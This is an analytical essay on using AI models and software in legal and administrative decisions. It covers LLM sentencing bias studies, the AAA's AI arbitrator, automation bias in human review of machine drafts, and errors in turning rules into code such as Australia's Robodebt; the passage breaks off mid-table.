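Even a careful blind test could miss a consistent error in an AI judge's awards. In *Chief Justice Robots*, Volokh proposes a contest between an AI judge and, say, ten average human judges, with a panel rating the opinions without knowing who wrote which. The AI passes if it persuades the panel at least as well as the average human. Comparing software with ordinary judges instead of ideal ones is fair, and Volokh expects software to be less prone to some kinds of bias. But a panel could find each £800 award well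 reasoned and not notice that all of them were £200 too low. To detect the error, it would have to compare the awards with a reliable outside figure, such as the claimants' proven losses.

The formula can also make human officials look better than they are. Suppose officials give an average of £1,100 to the half of claimants they find sympathetic and £900 to the rest. The overall average is still £1,000, so the bias in the table is zero, and the gap between the two groups is counted as part of the £300 of noise. If the claimants who receive less are mostly poor or mostly from one ethnic group, the agency has a discrimination problem but is recording it as random variation.

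### Models, retired judges and invented defendants

The direct evidence that models are more consistent than judges comes from sentencing. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compares versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges on two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences varied significantly less than the judges'. This consistency is an advantage for defendants, because the length of a prison sentence shouldn't depend on which judge hears the case.

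A model's closeness to the judges' average shows that it is accurate only if that average is about right, and nobody knows whether it is. This closeness therefore does not justify the study's inference that the models are also closer to "any plausible ground truth". For example, judges might average 24 months with a standard deviation of 8, while a model always gives 28. If the right sentence is 24 months, the model is much more accurate, with a mean squared error of 16 against the judges' 64. But if the right sentence is 12 months, the judges are more accurate, with an error of 12² + 8² = 208 against the model's 16² = 256.

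Two cases are also very few, and consistency is easiest to achieve when the file is unchanged. A harder test is whether the sentence stays the same when a detail that should not matter is changed. Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) ran this test on 16 models in *LLMs on Trial*. They produced 177,100 versions of 1,100 Chinese court documents, changing details such as the defendant's sex or wealth, the judge's age, or whether the court broadcast the trial online. They left out cases in which the law makes the detail relevant.

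On average, the sentence changed in roughly one document in six, even with the models' randomness setting at its minimum. Some of these changes were haphazard, but others had a clear direction, and 14 of the 15 models tested at that setting showed more such biases than chance would explain. The defendant's wealth affected sentences from 10 of 13 models. Where the defendant's sex affected a model's sentences, women generally got lighter ones, and where rural household registration had an effect, it tended to lengthen sentences. Earlier research found both patterns in human sentencing.

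Strict machines may not protect people from judges' prejudices, because a model can learn those prejudices from past judgments and apply them in every courtroom that uses it. Hu and colleagues found that the models whose sentences came closest to the real ones tended to be more biased, as we would expect if the real sentences were biased.

They also found fewer biases in the more erratic models and suggest that randomness hides bias. A simple calculation supports this. The number of cases an auditor needs to detect a given difference between two groups grows with the square of the standard deviation, so finding a £50 difference takes 225 times as many cases when the standard deviation of awards is £300 as when it is £20. Consistency is therefore valuable even in a biased machine, because an auditor can find the bias and have it corrected, whereas prejudice is much harder to detect in erratic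 officials.

None of these models was fit to sentence anybody, since their sentences differed from the courts' by an average of nearly 65 months. Most were small or medium-sized and did not reason at length before answering. Hu and colleagues saw no improvement in fairness from older to newer models, but much stronger ones have appeared since. GPT-5.6 matched the court's sentence exactly in 85% of the *JusticeAxis* cases, which suggests that accuracy, at least, has improved a great deal, although that test used different cases and gave the models more legal material. The link between accuracy and bias is a reason not to assume that the biases have shrunk too.

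Each model may answer consistently and still disagree with the others. In *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, Rizner reports an experiment on an old question in contract law: if a seller has promised goods to one buyer and another offers more, should the seller break the contract, fully compensate the first buyer and keep the difference? Rizner and Matthew Krzus collected 158,388 answers from five systems. In the basic version, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract in every run, Gemini Pro in 71.3% and Claude Opus 4.1 in 3.9%. All the systems correctly calculated the price at which breaking the contract would pay, about $2,001, so bad arithmetic doesn't explain their disagreement.

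GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were both highly consistent here, but they almost always gave sellers opposite advice. Changing the instructions could also change the answers. Telling the model to act as the client's attorney raised Opus 4.1's figure by 24.4 percentage points, lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 21 and left GPT-5's at 100%.

Filevine, a legal software company, published the full study as a working paper. The models in it gave advice instead of judging disputes, and a model that recommends breaking a contract might still award the right damages afterwards. But if models differ in the same way when they judge, the official who chooses the supplier will have decided a whole class of cases before anyone files one. Replacing the model could also reverse the results overnight, with no change in the written rules. Rizner recommends checking important advice on several systems, and suggests that parties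 who expect to use AI consider naming a "model of record" in advance. An institution could rerun a few hundred old cases before each change of model and publish how many results differ.

### Exceptions that other people can predict

Badly chosen categories cause part of the conflict between consistency and fairness. A deadline that allowed for illness would consistently treat Anna and Ben differently. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) distinguishes how detailed a law is from when its content is decided. People who complain that rules are crude often confuse the two, but a rule fixed in advance can draw as many distinctions as its author is willing to write.

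Written exceptions reduce predictability only slightly. If the 30-day period pauses while the buyer is in hospital, both sides can work out the result from a discharge letter. The seller loses some certainty because he can't tell whether a silent buyer is ill or satisfied. The marketplace can limit this loss by setting a final deadline, say 90 days after delivery, with no exceptions.

Detailed rules have their own problems. Schauer invents a park rule that bans vehicles by comparing the sum of their largest horizontal and vertical perimeters with that of the average large American car. The rule leaves nothing to discretion, but a park keeper would constantly misapply it. Software would apply it reliably, so institutions are tempted to write rules that no buyer could follow. Every written exception also has a limit, so if an exception for illness covers only hospital stays, a buyer who was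 just as ill at home loses.

**Hardship clauses** handle edge cases by letting someone depart from the rule. In England and Wales, section 33 of the Limitation Act 1980 lets a court set aside the usual three-year limit on personal injury claims if it thinks this fair after weighing factors such as the reasons for the delay and its effect on the evidence. The marketplace could let officials accept a late claim "where refusal would cause serious and undeserved hardship".

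Such clauses are expensive because most people who ask for an exception will not deserve one. Of 1,000 late claims, ten have a good excuse. Without the clause, the marketplace wrongly refuses all ten. If the clause leads officials to recognise nine of them but also forgive 5% of the other 990, the marketplace wrongly refuses one person and wrongly pays about 50. The clause is then worth having only if refusing a deserving person like Anna is at least 5.5 times as bad as paying an undeserving one like Ben. If officials can reduce the share they wrongly forgive from 5% to 1%, refusing Anna needs to be only 1.1 times as bad. Asking for a document before waiving anything matters more here than how generously the marketplace words the clause.

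The 50 lucky buyers will also tend to be those who can tell a persuasive story or use a chatbot to write one, so the clause brings back some of the favouritism that the deadline prevented.

Schauer discusses a narrower power, under which officials normally apply the rule even when it gives a poor result, and set it aside only when the result is absurd. A ban on vehicles in the park would still keep out a quiet electric golf cart that disturbs nobody, but not a war memorial in the form of a truck. Schauer acknowledges that this power makes the rule less predictable and leaves some poor results in place. In practice, officials may also either never use the power or use it whenever they disagree with the rule. The marketplace could watch for this by publishing the share of late claims that each official accepts, where a rate of zero or 40% would be a bad sign.

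**Departures that bind later cases** let others rely on one official's exception. Schauer describes the case of Hunter, a Vermont state senator who filed his papers for re-election at 5:03 p.m. on 21 July 1986, three minutes late. The county clerk refused them, saying she had no intention of breaking the law, "not for Jesus Christ himself". Hunter told the court that her office had wrongly instructed him to deliver the papers in person, and that he would otherwise have filed earlier that day. He cited a 1974 case in which Vermont's supreme court had excused someone who missed an election deadline after relying on an official's mistake, and he won.

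The earlier decision made the rules somewhat less predictable in 1974, when it surprised people who had trusted the deadline. By 1986, it was part of the law, and a candidate with a good lawyer could count on it. The clerk still refused Hunter, so an exception in a law report may not help until somebody goes to court. A marketplace would have to publish its exceptions and make sure that the software or staff handling the first decision apply them.

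Making an exception binding on later cases also disciplines the official who makes it. An official who wants to pay Anna has to write a reason that covers the next hospital patient, even a rude one, but not Ben. If she can't find one, she may want to pay Anna only because she likes her. The same duty should apply to refusals. As Schauer points out, a judge who had rejected Hunter's papers and cited only the deadline would have hidden that there was a choice. Language models could help by finding earlier exceptions that resemble a new claim, so the second patient benefits even if a different official is on duty.

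The drawback is that mistaken decisions also become binding. If the first official accepts "I was very busy at work" as an excuse from a persuasive buyer, the marketplace has more or less abolished its deadline. The marketplace could treat each new exception as provisional for six months and confirm it only after counting how many other claims it would let in. Withdrawing an exception would be unfair to a few buyers, but less unfair than keeping a bad one.

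For small sums, the institution can also pay for an exception itself instead of charging the other party. The seller has the strongest claim to a firm deadline, since he relied on it. If the marketplace refunds Anna from its own funds, he keeps his money and can still rely on the deadline. At £80 each, accepting 59 of every 1,000 late claims would cost about £4,700, including the 50 accepted by mistake. Paying for these refunds would give the marketplace a good reason to improve its checks or rewrite the rule. A payment would not have helped Hunter, who needed his name on the ballot.

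## When a person approves the machine's draft

An exception helps Anna only if somebody notices that her case calls for one. Under draft-and-review, the person who has to notice starts from a decision that software has already written. A careful reviewer corrects the software's mistakes, but when a draft comes back unchanged, nobody can tell from the decision whether the reviewer checked it carefully or just signed it.

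### A roofing dispute before the AI arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a not-for-profit organisation that runs arbitrations, uses this arrangement for real disputes. In November 2025 it opened its "AI arbitrator" to construction cases with two parties and no live witnesses. The parties get an ordinary arbitration unless both agree to use the AI arbitrator.

Suppose Rosa, a roofing subcontractor, claims $40,000 for extra work. The main contractor refuses to pay because the contract requires written notice within seven days, and Rosa gave it after 17 days. Rosa replies that the site manager told her on the phone not to bother with the paperwork. In many American states, an instruction like that can excuse late notice.

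Rosa uploads her position statement, evidence and legal authorities. The software summarises them, she corrects the summary, and the contractor does the same for its side. The software then writes a summary of the whole case, with a timeline and a list of the main issues, which both parties check. The American Arbitration Association calls the parties the "first level of human oversight" in *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). They should be good at it. Rosa has $40,000 at stake, so she is likely to notice if the phone call is missing from the summary.

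A human arbitrator reads the software's summaries with the parties' comments. According to National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026), the arbitrator then confirms the structure for the software's legal analysis. This early step may matter more than the final review. If the arbitrator adds "did the contractor waive written notice?" to the list of issues, the software has to address it. Otherwise, the arbitrator has to notice later that a finished and probably well-written award skips the question.

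The software then analyses each issue, the arbitrator comments on the analysis, and the software drafts an award. The arbitrator revises the draft as needed, signs it and issues it.

The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page explains that the parties see neither the analysis nor the draft. If the draft mentioned the phone call in its timeline and then rejected Rosa's claim because her notice was ten days late, she would spot the gap in a minute. But the first version she sees is the final award, so only the arbitrator could catch the gap before then.

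The American Arbitration Association assures parties on its website that the software "does not make case decisions on its own". Under its rules for the process, however, the parties consent to the AI making a "preliminary decision", which the human arbitrator reviews, validates and finalises. The description in the rules is more candid, because an arbitrator who changes nothing leaves the software's result in place.

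ADR Chambers (2026), a Canadian competitor, gives its reviewer a narrower job. On the platform it launched for small disputes, software makes the findings and reaches a decision, and a human arbitrator then confirms "that the reasoning is sound". A reviewer who takes that description literally will miss some errors, because a soundly reasoned award can still rest on a misread invoice.

### The missing figure

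The AAA trained its system on more than 1,500 past construction awards, with corrections from experienced arbitrators, according to Akin's *International Arbitration* (2026). Two construction lawyers writing in Law360 (2025) put the number at about 1,400. Either way, the collection is small and specialised, which is one reason the AAA started with such a narrow type of case.

The association's website now offers the AI arbitrator for commercial as well as construction disputes, but still only in two-party cases decided on documents alone. In March 2026 the American Arbitration Association (2026) also announced a "Resolution Simulator", which lets one party submit its own case and receive a simulated decision. No human arbitrator issues an award in the simulation, and the result is not binding.

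The advertised savings are 20–25% of the time and 35–45% of the cost. The American Arbitration Association gave nearly the same figures, based on "early testing", in *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* in October 2025, three weeks before the launch. They may well be right, but they predate the first real case, so they don't measure how real cases have gone. Akin also reports a more ambitious projection, that a case which usually takes 60 to 75 days will take 30 to 45. A saving of 20–25% would only shorten it to between 45 and 60 days.

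These figures don't measure the quality of the awards. The AAA says it evaluates the system for reliability and bias, but it doesn't report on its AI arbitrator page how often arbitrators change a draft or how often a change affects who wins. In February 2026, Akin's lawyers were waiting for more reliable data on how people perceive the awards before writing about the subject again.

Gorer (2026) warns in *AI Arbitration* that arbitrators could become reviewers of software output, approving a result after the fact instead of reasoning their own way to it. Omer Er, a New York lawyer quoted in Mealey's International Arbitration Report's *International Arbitration Experts Discuss The Use Of An AI Arbitrator*, wants the arbitrator to be an "active editor" rather than a passive endorser. That is hard to disagree with, but an institution needs some way to tell whether its arbitrators are editing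 drafts or just endorsing them.

### Fifty errors in, forty-nine out

We can treat the reviewer as an error detector, judged by the share of wrong drafts they correct and the share of sound drafts they spoil.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 drafts are wrong. A reviewer who checks them all corrects 40% of the wrong drafts, which leaves 30 errors, but also wrongly changes 2% of the 950 correct ones, which adds 19. Review therefore reduces the total from 50 errors to 49, and at £40 per draft it costs the institution £40,000.

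In general, if a share *e* of the drafts is wrong, the reviewer corrects a share *d* of the wrong ones and spoils a share *f* of the sound ones, then the share of wrong decisions after review is

*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Review reduces errors only if *d*/*f* > (1 − *e*)/*e*. When 5% of drafts are wrong, the right-hand side is 19, so the reviewer must be more than 19 times as likely to change a wrong draft as a sound one. The reviewer above is 20 times as likely, which just meets the condition.

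This condition gets harder to meet as the software improves. Here is the same reviewer with better and worse software:

| Wrong drafts per 1,000 | Errors after review |
|---|---|
| 200 | 136 |
| 50 | 49 |
| 20 | about 32 |
| 10 | about 26 |

A reviewer who is well worth having when the software is poor more than doubles the number of mistakes when the software is good, even when working just as carefully. If only 1% of drafts are wrong, a reviewer who catches 40% of the errors reduces the total number of mistakes only by introducing errors into fewer than about four in every 1,000 sound drafts.

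The count leaves out how much each mistake matters. If the 20 corrected drafts would have put families out of their homes and the 19 spoiled ones cost somebody £30 each, the review was worth doing. The count also treats every spotted error as fixed. This is right for a claim with a yes-or-no answer, but an arbitrator who correctly sees that $40,000 is too much may replace it with a figure that is too low.

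### Why reviewers miss things

A reviewer who reads only the draft cannot detect many of the errors. Suppose that 10 of the 50 wrong drafts contain a wrong sum or contradict themselves, 25 conflict with a document in the file, and 15 depend on a fact that nobody collected. A reviewer who reads only the draft can catch at most 10 of them (20%), while one who also reads the whole file can catch up to 35 (70%). Catching the other 15 requires contacting the parties.

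Reading the file takes time that the institution wanted to save. Suppose deciding a case from scratch takes 90 minutes, 50 to read the file and 40 to write the decision. A reviewer who reads the whole file and then spends 10 minutes on the draft saves a third of that time, while one who spends 15 minutes on the draft and never opens the file saves five-sixths. If a manager sets workloads assuming the larger saving, reviewers can't catch more than 20% of the errors, however conscientious they are.

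Rare errors are also easier to miss. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images, a task similar to screening luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Reading a legal decision is a different task, so these percentages won't apply to it. But if reviewers of legal decisions also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, better software will lower their catch rate at the point where the table above already shows review doing harm.

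When a tired official gets a case wrong, the written decision often contains a muddled paragraph or a conclusion that doesn't follow. A language model's draft lacks this warning sign because the model writes equally fluent prose whether its answer is right or wrong. Its refusal of Anna's claim could be clear and well organised yet, like the written reasons in Katz and Zamir's experiments, never mention fairness.

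Blame affects reviewers too. Let *q* be the probability, in the reviewer's own mind, that the draft is wrong. If approving a wrong draft brings blame *A* and changing a sound one brings blame *C*, a reviewer who wants to avoid blame changes the draft only when

*q* > *C*/(*A* + *C*)

An official who expects equal blame for approving a bad draft and overriding a good one will override when the draft seems more than 50% likely to be wrong. But an official who approves a bad draft can blame the software, while one who overrides a good draft takes the blame alone. If that makes the blame for a mistaken override four times as great, the official will approve the draft unless it seems at least 80% likely to be wrong. Small procedural details can also raise this threshold. Many organisations would naturally require written reasons for departing from the draft but not for accepting it, which makes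 approval easier.

Experience helps reviewers catch a machine's errors, but perhaps less than one would hope. In a mammography study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023), 27 radiologists with full access to the X-rays classified them after seeing what they believed was an AI system's suggestion. When the suggestion was right, the most experienced radiologists chose the right category 82% of the time, and the least experienced 80%. When it was wrong, the figures fell to 46% and 20%.

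Automation bias, the tendency to check a machine's output less than one's own judgment, has several causes. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) make this point in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, criticizing the European Union's AI Act, which requires the companies that build high-risk systems to help reviewers stay aware of the bias. The reviewers' employer controls many of the causes, such as workload and incentives. An official with 15 minutes per case may not have time to open the file, even if fully aware of the bias.

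Familiarity with AI might make matters worse. In a survey by the American Arbitration Association (AAA) and the legal research company Jus Mundi, arbitration professionals who regularly use AI reported significantly more trust in it than those who don't (AAA, *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience*, 2026). Regular users may have learned that it works, or people who trusted it from the start may use it more. Either way, trust has drawbacks as well as benefits in a reviewer whose job is to find mistakes.

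### Checking a decision with no answer key

A radiologist can eventually learn from a biopsy whether a shadow was cancer, but no comparable test can settle Rosa's claim. One competent arbitrator may think the phone call excused the late notice, while another may think a clear contract term should prevail. Laux and Ruschemeier see this as a serious obstacle to enforcing any duty against automation bias, because proving that a reviewer relied too much on the machine requires knowing what an unbiased reviewer would have decided.

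Mistakes in approved drafts are even harder to discover in arbitration, where an arbitrator may approve many bad drafts and never learn of the errors. American courts will set aside an award for fraud, partiality or a serious procedural failure, but generally not because the arbitrator got the law or the facts wrong. Most awards are also confidential.

An institution can measure how much a draft influences arbitrators without knowing who ought to win. It could take 100 past cases that could reasonably have gone either way and have the software write two drafts for each, one for the claimant and one for the respondent. Each arbitrator then gets one of the two at random. If claimants win 70% of the time when the draft favours them and 30% when it favours the respondent, the draft alone moves their win rate by 40 percentage points. If arbitrators decided for themselves, the difference would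 be near zero. The test excludes easy cases because a good draft should sway the arbitrator in those.

The test takes a few hundred hours of arbitrators' time. The AAA has the closed cases and a panel of trained arbitrators, so it could run the test now, provided it uses disputes the software was not trained on.

### Judges who ignored the score

Older research on American judges suggests that there are problems besides passive approval. From the 2000s, many courts gave judges a risk score estimating how likely a defendant was to reoffend or miss a hearing. These scores are much simpler than a drafted judgment, and judges often disregarded them.

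In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied how judges in Virginia used risk scores in sentencing. Defendants with high scores got longer sentences than before and those with low scores got shorter ones, so the scores influenced judges. But the researchers found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. One reason was that judges kept giving young defendants lighter sentences, even though youth is among the strongest predictors of reoffending and so raised their scores. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time.

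Alex Albright's *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) looked at bail in Kentucky, where a 2011 law made judges consult a risk score and recommended release without money bail for people at low or moderate risk. Judges could override the recommendation, and among moderate-risk defendants they did so more often for Black people than for similar white people. Judges in whiter counties also followed the recommendations more than judges elsewhere, which widened the racial gap across the state.

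Green's *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), the best-known attack on this kind of safeguard, draws on both studies. Green reviewed 41 laws, guidelines and court documents that call for human oversight of government software. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 require human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely. He concludes that the vast majority of the research shows people failing at the oversight these policies assign them, because they accept bad advice and reject good advice. Police in London, for example, judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct at three times the true rate.

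He adds the political objection that requiring a human in the loop lets an agency defend a bad system by pointing to the human. When something goes wrong, a caseworker takes the blame instead of the people who bought the software.

The evidence is more mixed than the conclusion, though. Green himself cites a study of child-welfare screening in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the software's errors. Whether the Virginia judges overrode the score badly depends on what sentencing is for. Someone who cares only about reoffending will say they did. But courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because young people are less culpable, and a score that predicts reoffending doesn't account for culpability. As with Rosa's award, we can't count the errors until we agree on the right answer. Albright's finding is much harder to defend, since no legitimate aim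 of bail justifies treating Black defendants more harshly than similar white ones.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Eli Ben-Michael, Kosuke Imai and colleagues, 2025) uses a randomised trial in which a judge saw a risk score in some cases and not in others. Showing the judge the score didn't make decisions about cash bail more accurate, but replacing the judge with the score, or with a language model, would have made them worse.

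Officials may also follow advice selectively, accepting it when it fits their existing beliefs about a group. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested this in three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants did not follow an algorithm's prediction more than an identical one from a human expert, so there was no sign of automation bias in that sense. In the second experiment, they followed advice more readily when it matched an ethnic stereotype, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The researchers did not find this pattern when they repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants. They suggest that the childcare benefits scandal, then in the Dutch news, had made officials wary of discrimination. This explanation is plausible, but they arrived at it after seeing the results, and it would be unwise to rely on a national scandal to keep reviewers alert.

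The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (2025) got a more discouraging result from 1,400 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who reviewed AI recommendations about whom to hire or lend to. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. A benefit officer reviewing recommended refusals does very similar work, although hiring and lending aren't adjudication.

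All these reviewers saw a score or a recommendation. A drafted award gives reviewers more to check, because it cites documents they can open and sets out reasoning they can test, but the same material can also persuade them. We can't tell from the bail studies or the hiring experiment which effect is stronger.

### Making the agency prove that review works

Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm in important decisions, an agency would have to explain in writing why the algorithm is suitable and give evidence that the planned human review works. It would then publish this justification, and could start using the algorithm only after the public had reviewed and approved the justification. Without good evidence that people can catch the algorithm's mistakes, the agency could not cite human review as a reason to use it.

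Testing whether drafts help officials make fewer errors is sensible but expensive. Suppose an agency wants to show that officials with drafts get 3% of cases wrong, compared with 5% for officials without them. It needs about 1,500 cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance. It also needs a reference answer for each case. If three senior officials decide each of the 3,000 cases independently, at £40 a decision, the reference answers alone cost £360,000. A national benefits agency could afford that, but an arbitral body with a few hundred cases a year wouldn't have enough cases for the test.

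We should not hold software-assisted decisions to a higher standard than decisions people make without software. Nobody demanded a trial before letting officials decide benefit claims by hand, although tribunals often revise benefit decisions on appeal. A fair test compares the official alone, the software alone, and the official working with the software's draft. If the official with the draft does no better than the software alone, the agency is paying for reviewers who don't improve the decisions. If the official does worse with the draft than without it, the agency should stop using the software.

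### Writing down an answer first

The most promising remedy is to have reviewers read the file and write two lines on who should win and why before they open the software's draft.

Suppose that officials working alone get 10% of cases wrong and the software gets 5% wrong, that each case has only two possible answers, and that their mistakes are independent. In 1,000 cases, they will both be wrong in about five. They will disagree in about 140, which the agency can send to a second official. If that official settles 90% of the disagreements correctly, 14 will be decided wrongly, bringing the total to 19 errors, compared with 49 for the reviewer who started from the draft.

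The official's errors won't be independent of the software's, since both work from the same file and the same gaps will mislead both. If the official makes the same mistake in half of the software's 50 errors, nobody flags those 25 cases. The two disagree in another 100 cases, ten of which are decided wrongly. That makes 35 errors, which is still a clear improvement.

On the earlier figures, the official spends 50 minutes reading, five writing down an answer and ten comparing it with the draft. A 90-minute case therefore takes 65 minutes, instead of the 15 needed for a quick look at the draft. The second official's time is additional. An agency that bought the software to halve its staff will be unhappy with this.

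Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested designs that made people think before relying on an AI system's suggestions, for instance by asking for their own answer first. These designs reduced over-reliance more than explaining the AI's suggestions did, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most. An institution that chooses its review screen by asking staff which one they prefer may well choose one that does less to prevent over-reliance.

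The AAA could add this step easily, because its arbitrators are already involved before the draft exists. After confirming the list of issues in Rosa's case, the arbitrator could record a provisional view on each one before seeing the software's analysis.

### Planting mistakes

Airports test their baggage screeners by projecting fake weapons onto X-ray images of real bags. An agency could test its reviewers the same way by giving them some drafts with known mistakes, counting how many they catch, and stopping any missed drafts before they reach anybody.

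An agency that plants errors in drafts can measure the catch rate directly, because it already knows which answers are wrong. Planting also makes errors less rare, which should help if reviewers behave like Wolfe's volunteers, who missed more targets when targets were rare. But estimates from small samples are imprecise. If a reviewer catches eight of 20 planted errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 64%. With 40 out of 100, the range narrows to between 30% and 50%. An agency should therefore pool results across a whole office and be cautious about ranking individual reviewers.

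The mistakes an agency plants in drafts to test its reviewers have to resemble real ones. A wrong claimant's name is easy to plant and easy to catch. A draft that lists a phone call in its timeline and then ignores it takes a lawyer half an hour to prepare, but the agency learns much more from whether reviewers catch the error. The agency also has to include drafts it knows are sound. Otherwise reviewers will learn to change everything that looks odd, and nobody will notice when they spoil a correct draft.

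The AAA already trains its arbitrators to review the software's work, and that training could include closed cases with planted errors. Planting errors in live arbitrations would be awkward, since the parties are paying for the arbitrator's time.

### Publishing how often reviewers say no

The cheapest remedy is to publish the share of drafts that reviewers override. On its own, this override rate says surprisingly little. Take three reviewers who each handle 1,000 drafts, 50 of them wrong, and who each change 39:

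| Reviewer | Wrong drafts corrected | Sound drafts spoiled | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes only wrong drafts | 39 | 0 | 11 |
| Catches 40%, spoils 2% | 20 | 19 | 49 |
| Picks drafts at random | about 2 | about 37 | about 85 |

All three would report an override rate of 3.9%. A manager with a 4% target would be satisfied with any of them, and reviewers who are short of their quota can always meet it by changing sound drafts.

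The rate at which reviewers change drafts is more useful at the extremes. If an office changes none of 5,000 drafts, either the software is nearly perfect or nobody is reading them, and planting a few errors would quickly show which. The figures are also more useful when an institution separates corrected typing errors from changed amounts and reversed outcomes, and records which side each change favored. If reviewers often turn approvals into refusals but never the reverse, the staff may be too strict or the software too lenient.

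Arbitrators have their own reason to keep such a record. Lawyers writing in Law360 expect losing parties to challenge awards by questioning whether the arbitrator exercised independent judgment. A log of what the arbitrator read, questioned and changed would help to answer that. It could also support the challenge, for example if it showed that the arbitrator signed a 40-page draft four minutes after opening it.

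### Letting Rosa read the draft

The losing party has a much stronger incentive to find an error than the reviewer, who gains little from finding one. Many California trial courts already use this incentive by having the judge publish a tentative ruling before the hearing, so the lawyers know which point they have to attack.

The AAA could do the same by sending both parties the draft award and giving each party one page to identify its most serious mistake. Rosa would write that the draft ignores the phone call. The arbitrator would then have to open the file to answer a specific question, instead of having 40 pages to approve.

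Losing parties will complain about sound drafts as well. If every loser writes a page and an arbitrator needs 20 minutes to check it, 1,000 cases take an extra 333 hours. Some arbitrators will yield to the party that writes better or uses a better chatbot. The parties would also learn what the software proposed, so whenever the arbitrator departed from it, the side the draft favored would feel cheated. That may be why the AAA keeps the draft private, although it already trusts the parties to check everything before it.

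## When one wrong rule is applied to everyone

Suppose Rosa persuades the arbitrator that the phone call excused her late notice. The arbitrator corrects the award, and Rosa gets paid. But if the draft ignored the call because somebody set up the software to check only dates, every other subcontractor with a similar phone call gets the same faulty draft. Correcting Rosa's award doesn't help them, and a reviewer who sees one case at a time may never learn that the cases share a mistake.

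Governments in Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands have each harmed thousands of people by applying one wrong rule to all of them. Software played a different part in each case, and people caused much of the harm in the Netherlands.

### Turning a refund rule into a program

Before software can run a legal rule, somebody has to choose which facts it will check, where those facts come from, how the conditions fit together and what happens when a fact is missing. Suppose the full terms of Anna's marketplace contain these phrases:

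| Words in the terms | What the programmer has to decide |
|---|---|
| "arrive more than seven days late" | Whether a courier's scan counts as arrival if the parcel went to a neighbour |
| "claims within 30 days" | Whether the day of delivery counts, and whether a half-finished form is a claim |
| "unless the buyer caused the delay" | Whether to pay or refuse if neither side proves who caused it |
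| "the marketplace may accept a late claim" | Who uses this power, and what information they need |

The third row concerns the burden of proof, which determines who loses when a fact stays uncertain. An official would normally expect the seller to show that the buyer caused the delay. A program that pays only after the buyer ticks "I did not cause the delay" shifts that burden to the buyer, and anyone who misses the box loses. In the last row, the terms let the marketplace decide whether to accept a late claim. If the program has no input for that decision, it rejects every late claim, even though the terms haven't changed.

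Even simple rules leave room for these choices. Lisa Shay and colleagues (2013) gave 52 programmers the speed limits and recorded speeds from one car's commute, and asked each to write a program that issued speeding tickets. Some programs issued no tickets, while others issued one for every reading above the limit.

Language models can now do the translation, so it takes much less work to produce, but it is not obviously easier to check. Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026), in *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification*, tried this on the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. One AI agent wrote three things: a short story that raised a legal question, a list of facts from the story, and a "rule tree" of conditions and exceptions. A conventional program then applied the tree to the facts and answered yes or no. It treated any fact missing from the list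 as not established, and a rule failed if any of its exceptions was met.

Four more AI agents scored each sample out of 100 for its story, format, logic and law. A sample passed if its average reached about 70, so it could score 15 on the law and still pass with 90 on each of the other three. Of the 400 samples that passed, human reviewers picked 120 that looked clear and unambiguous, and a legal expert checked the reviewers' verdicts. Because of this selection, we can't use the study to estimate how common errors are, but the errors it found in such clear cases are instructive.

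In one story, an outside clinic examined factory workers, and the employer's personnel department wanted the details, including anxiety scores and medication. The GDPR lets health professionals use such data for occupational medicine, but the rule tree applied this exception to the whole health programme. The software followed the tree without error and so wrongly allowed the employer to use the data for staffing as well.

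In another story, a customer asked a company for her data so that she could move to a competitor. The company should check her identity before sending anything. The rule tree made a completed check a condition of having the right, so until the check was finished, the program would report that she had no right to her data. In law, she had the right and only had to wait.

A third rule tree reversed the burden of proof. It listed eight grounds that can justify using sensitive data and required an explicit fact that each one did *not* apply. Lawyers would assume that no ground applies until somebody establishes one. The tree reached the right answer only because the list of facts happened to rule out all eight grounds.

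Nguyen and colleagues conclude that automated checks can't reliably find such errors and that people still have to look for them. Those people need well-targeted tests. A lawyer who hasn't seen the code could write two cases for each exception, one that falls just inside it and one just outside. The institution could also rerun each story with one fact deleted at a time and see who loses. For a story with 12 facts, this takes 12 extra runs, and it would have exposed the third error immediately.

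### How averaging creates a false debt

Robodebt, as it is popularly known, was the system Australia used from July 2015 to November 2019 to recover overpaid benefits. It used only arithmetic and no AI. Australian law based many benefits on a person's earnings in each fortnight, which recipients reported every two weeks. The tax office held earnings figures from employers that covered much longer periods. Robodebt divided those figures evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported.

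Here is how that could go wrong, with simplified benefit rates. A benefit pays $600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. Mia earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims nothing. Then her shifts stop, and for the other 13 fortnights she correctly reports no earnings and receives $600 each time. Her employer still lists her as a casual worker, so the tax record shows $26,000 for the full year, an average of $1,000 a fortnight.

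| While Mia was claiming | What happened | What the software assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per fortnight | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | $600 | $150 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | $7,800 | $1,950 |
| Debt | $0 | $5,850 |

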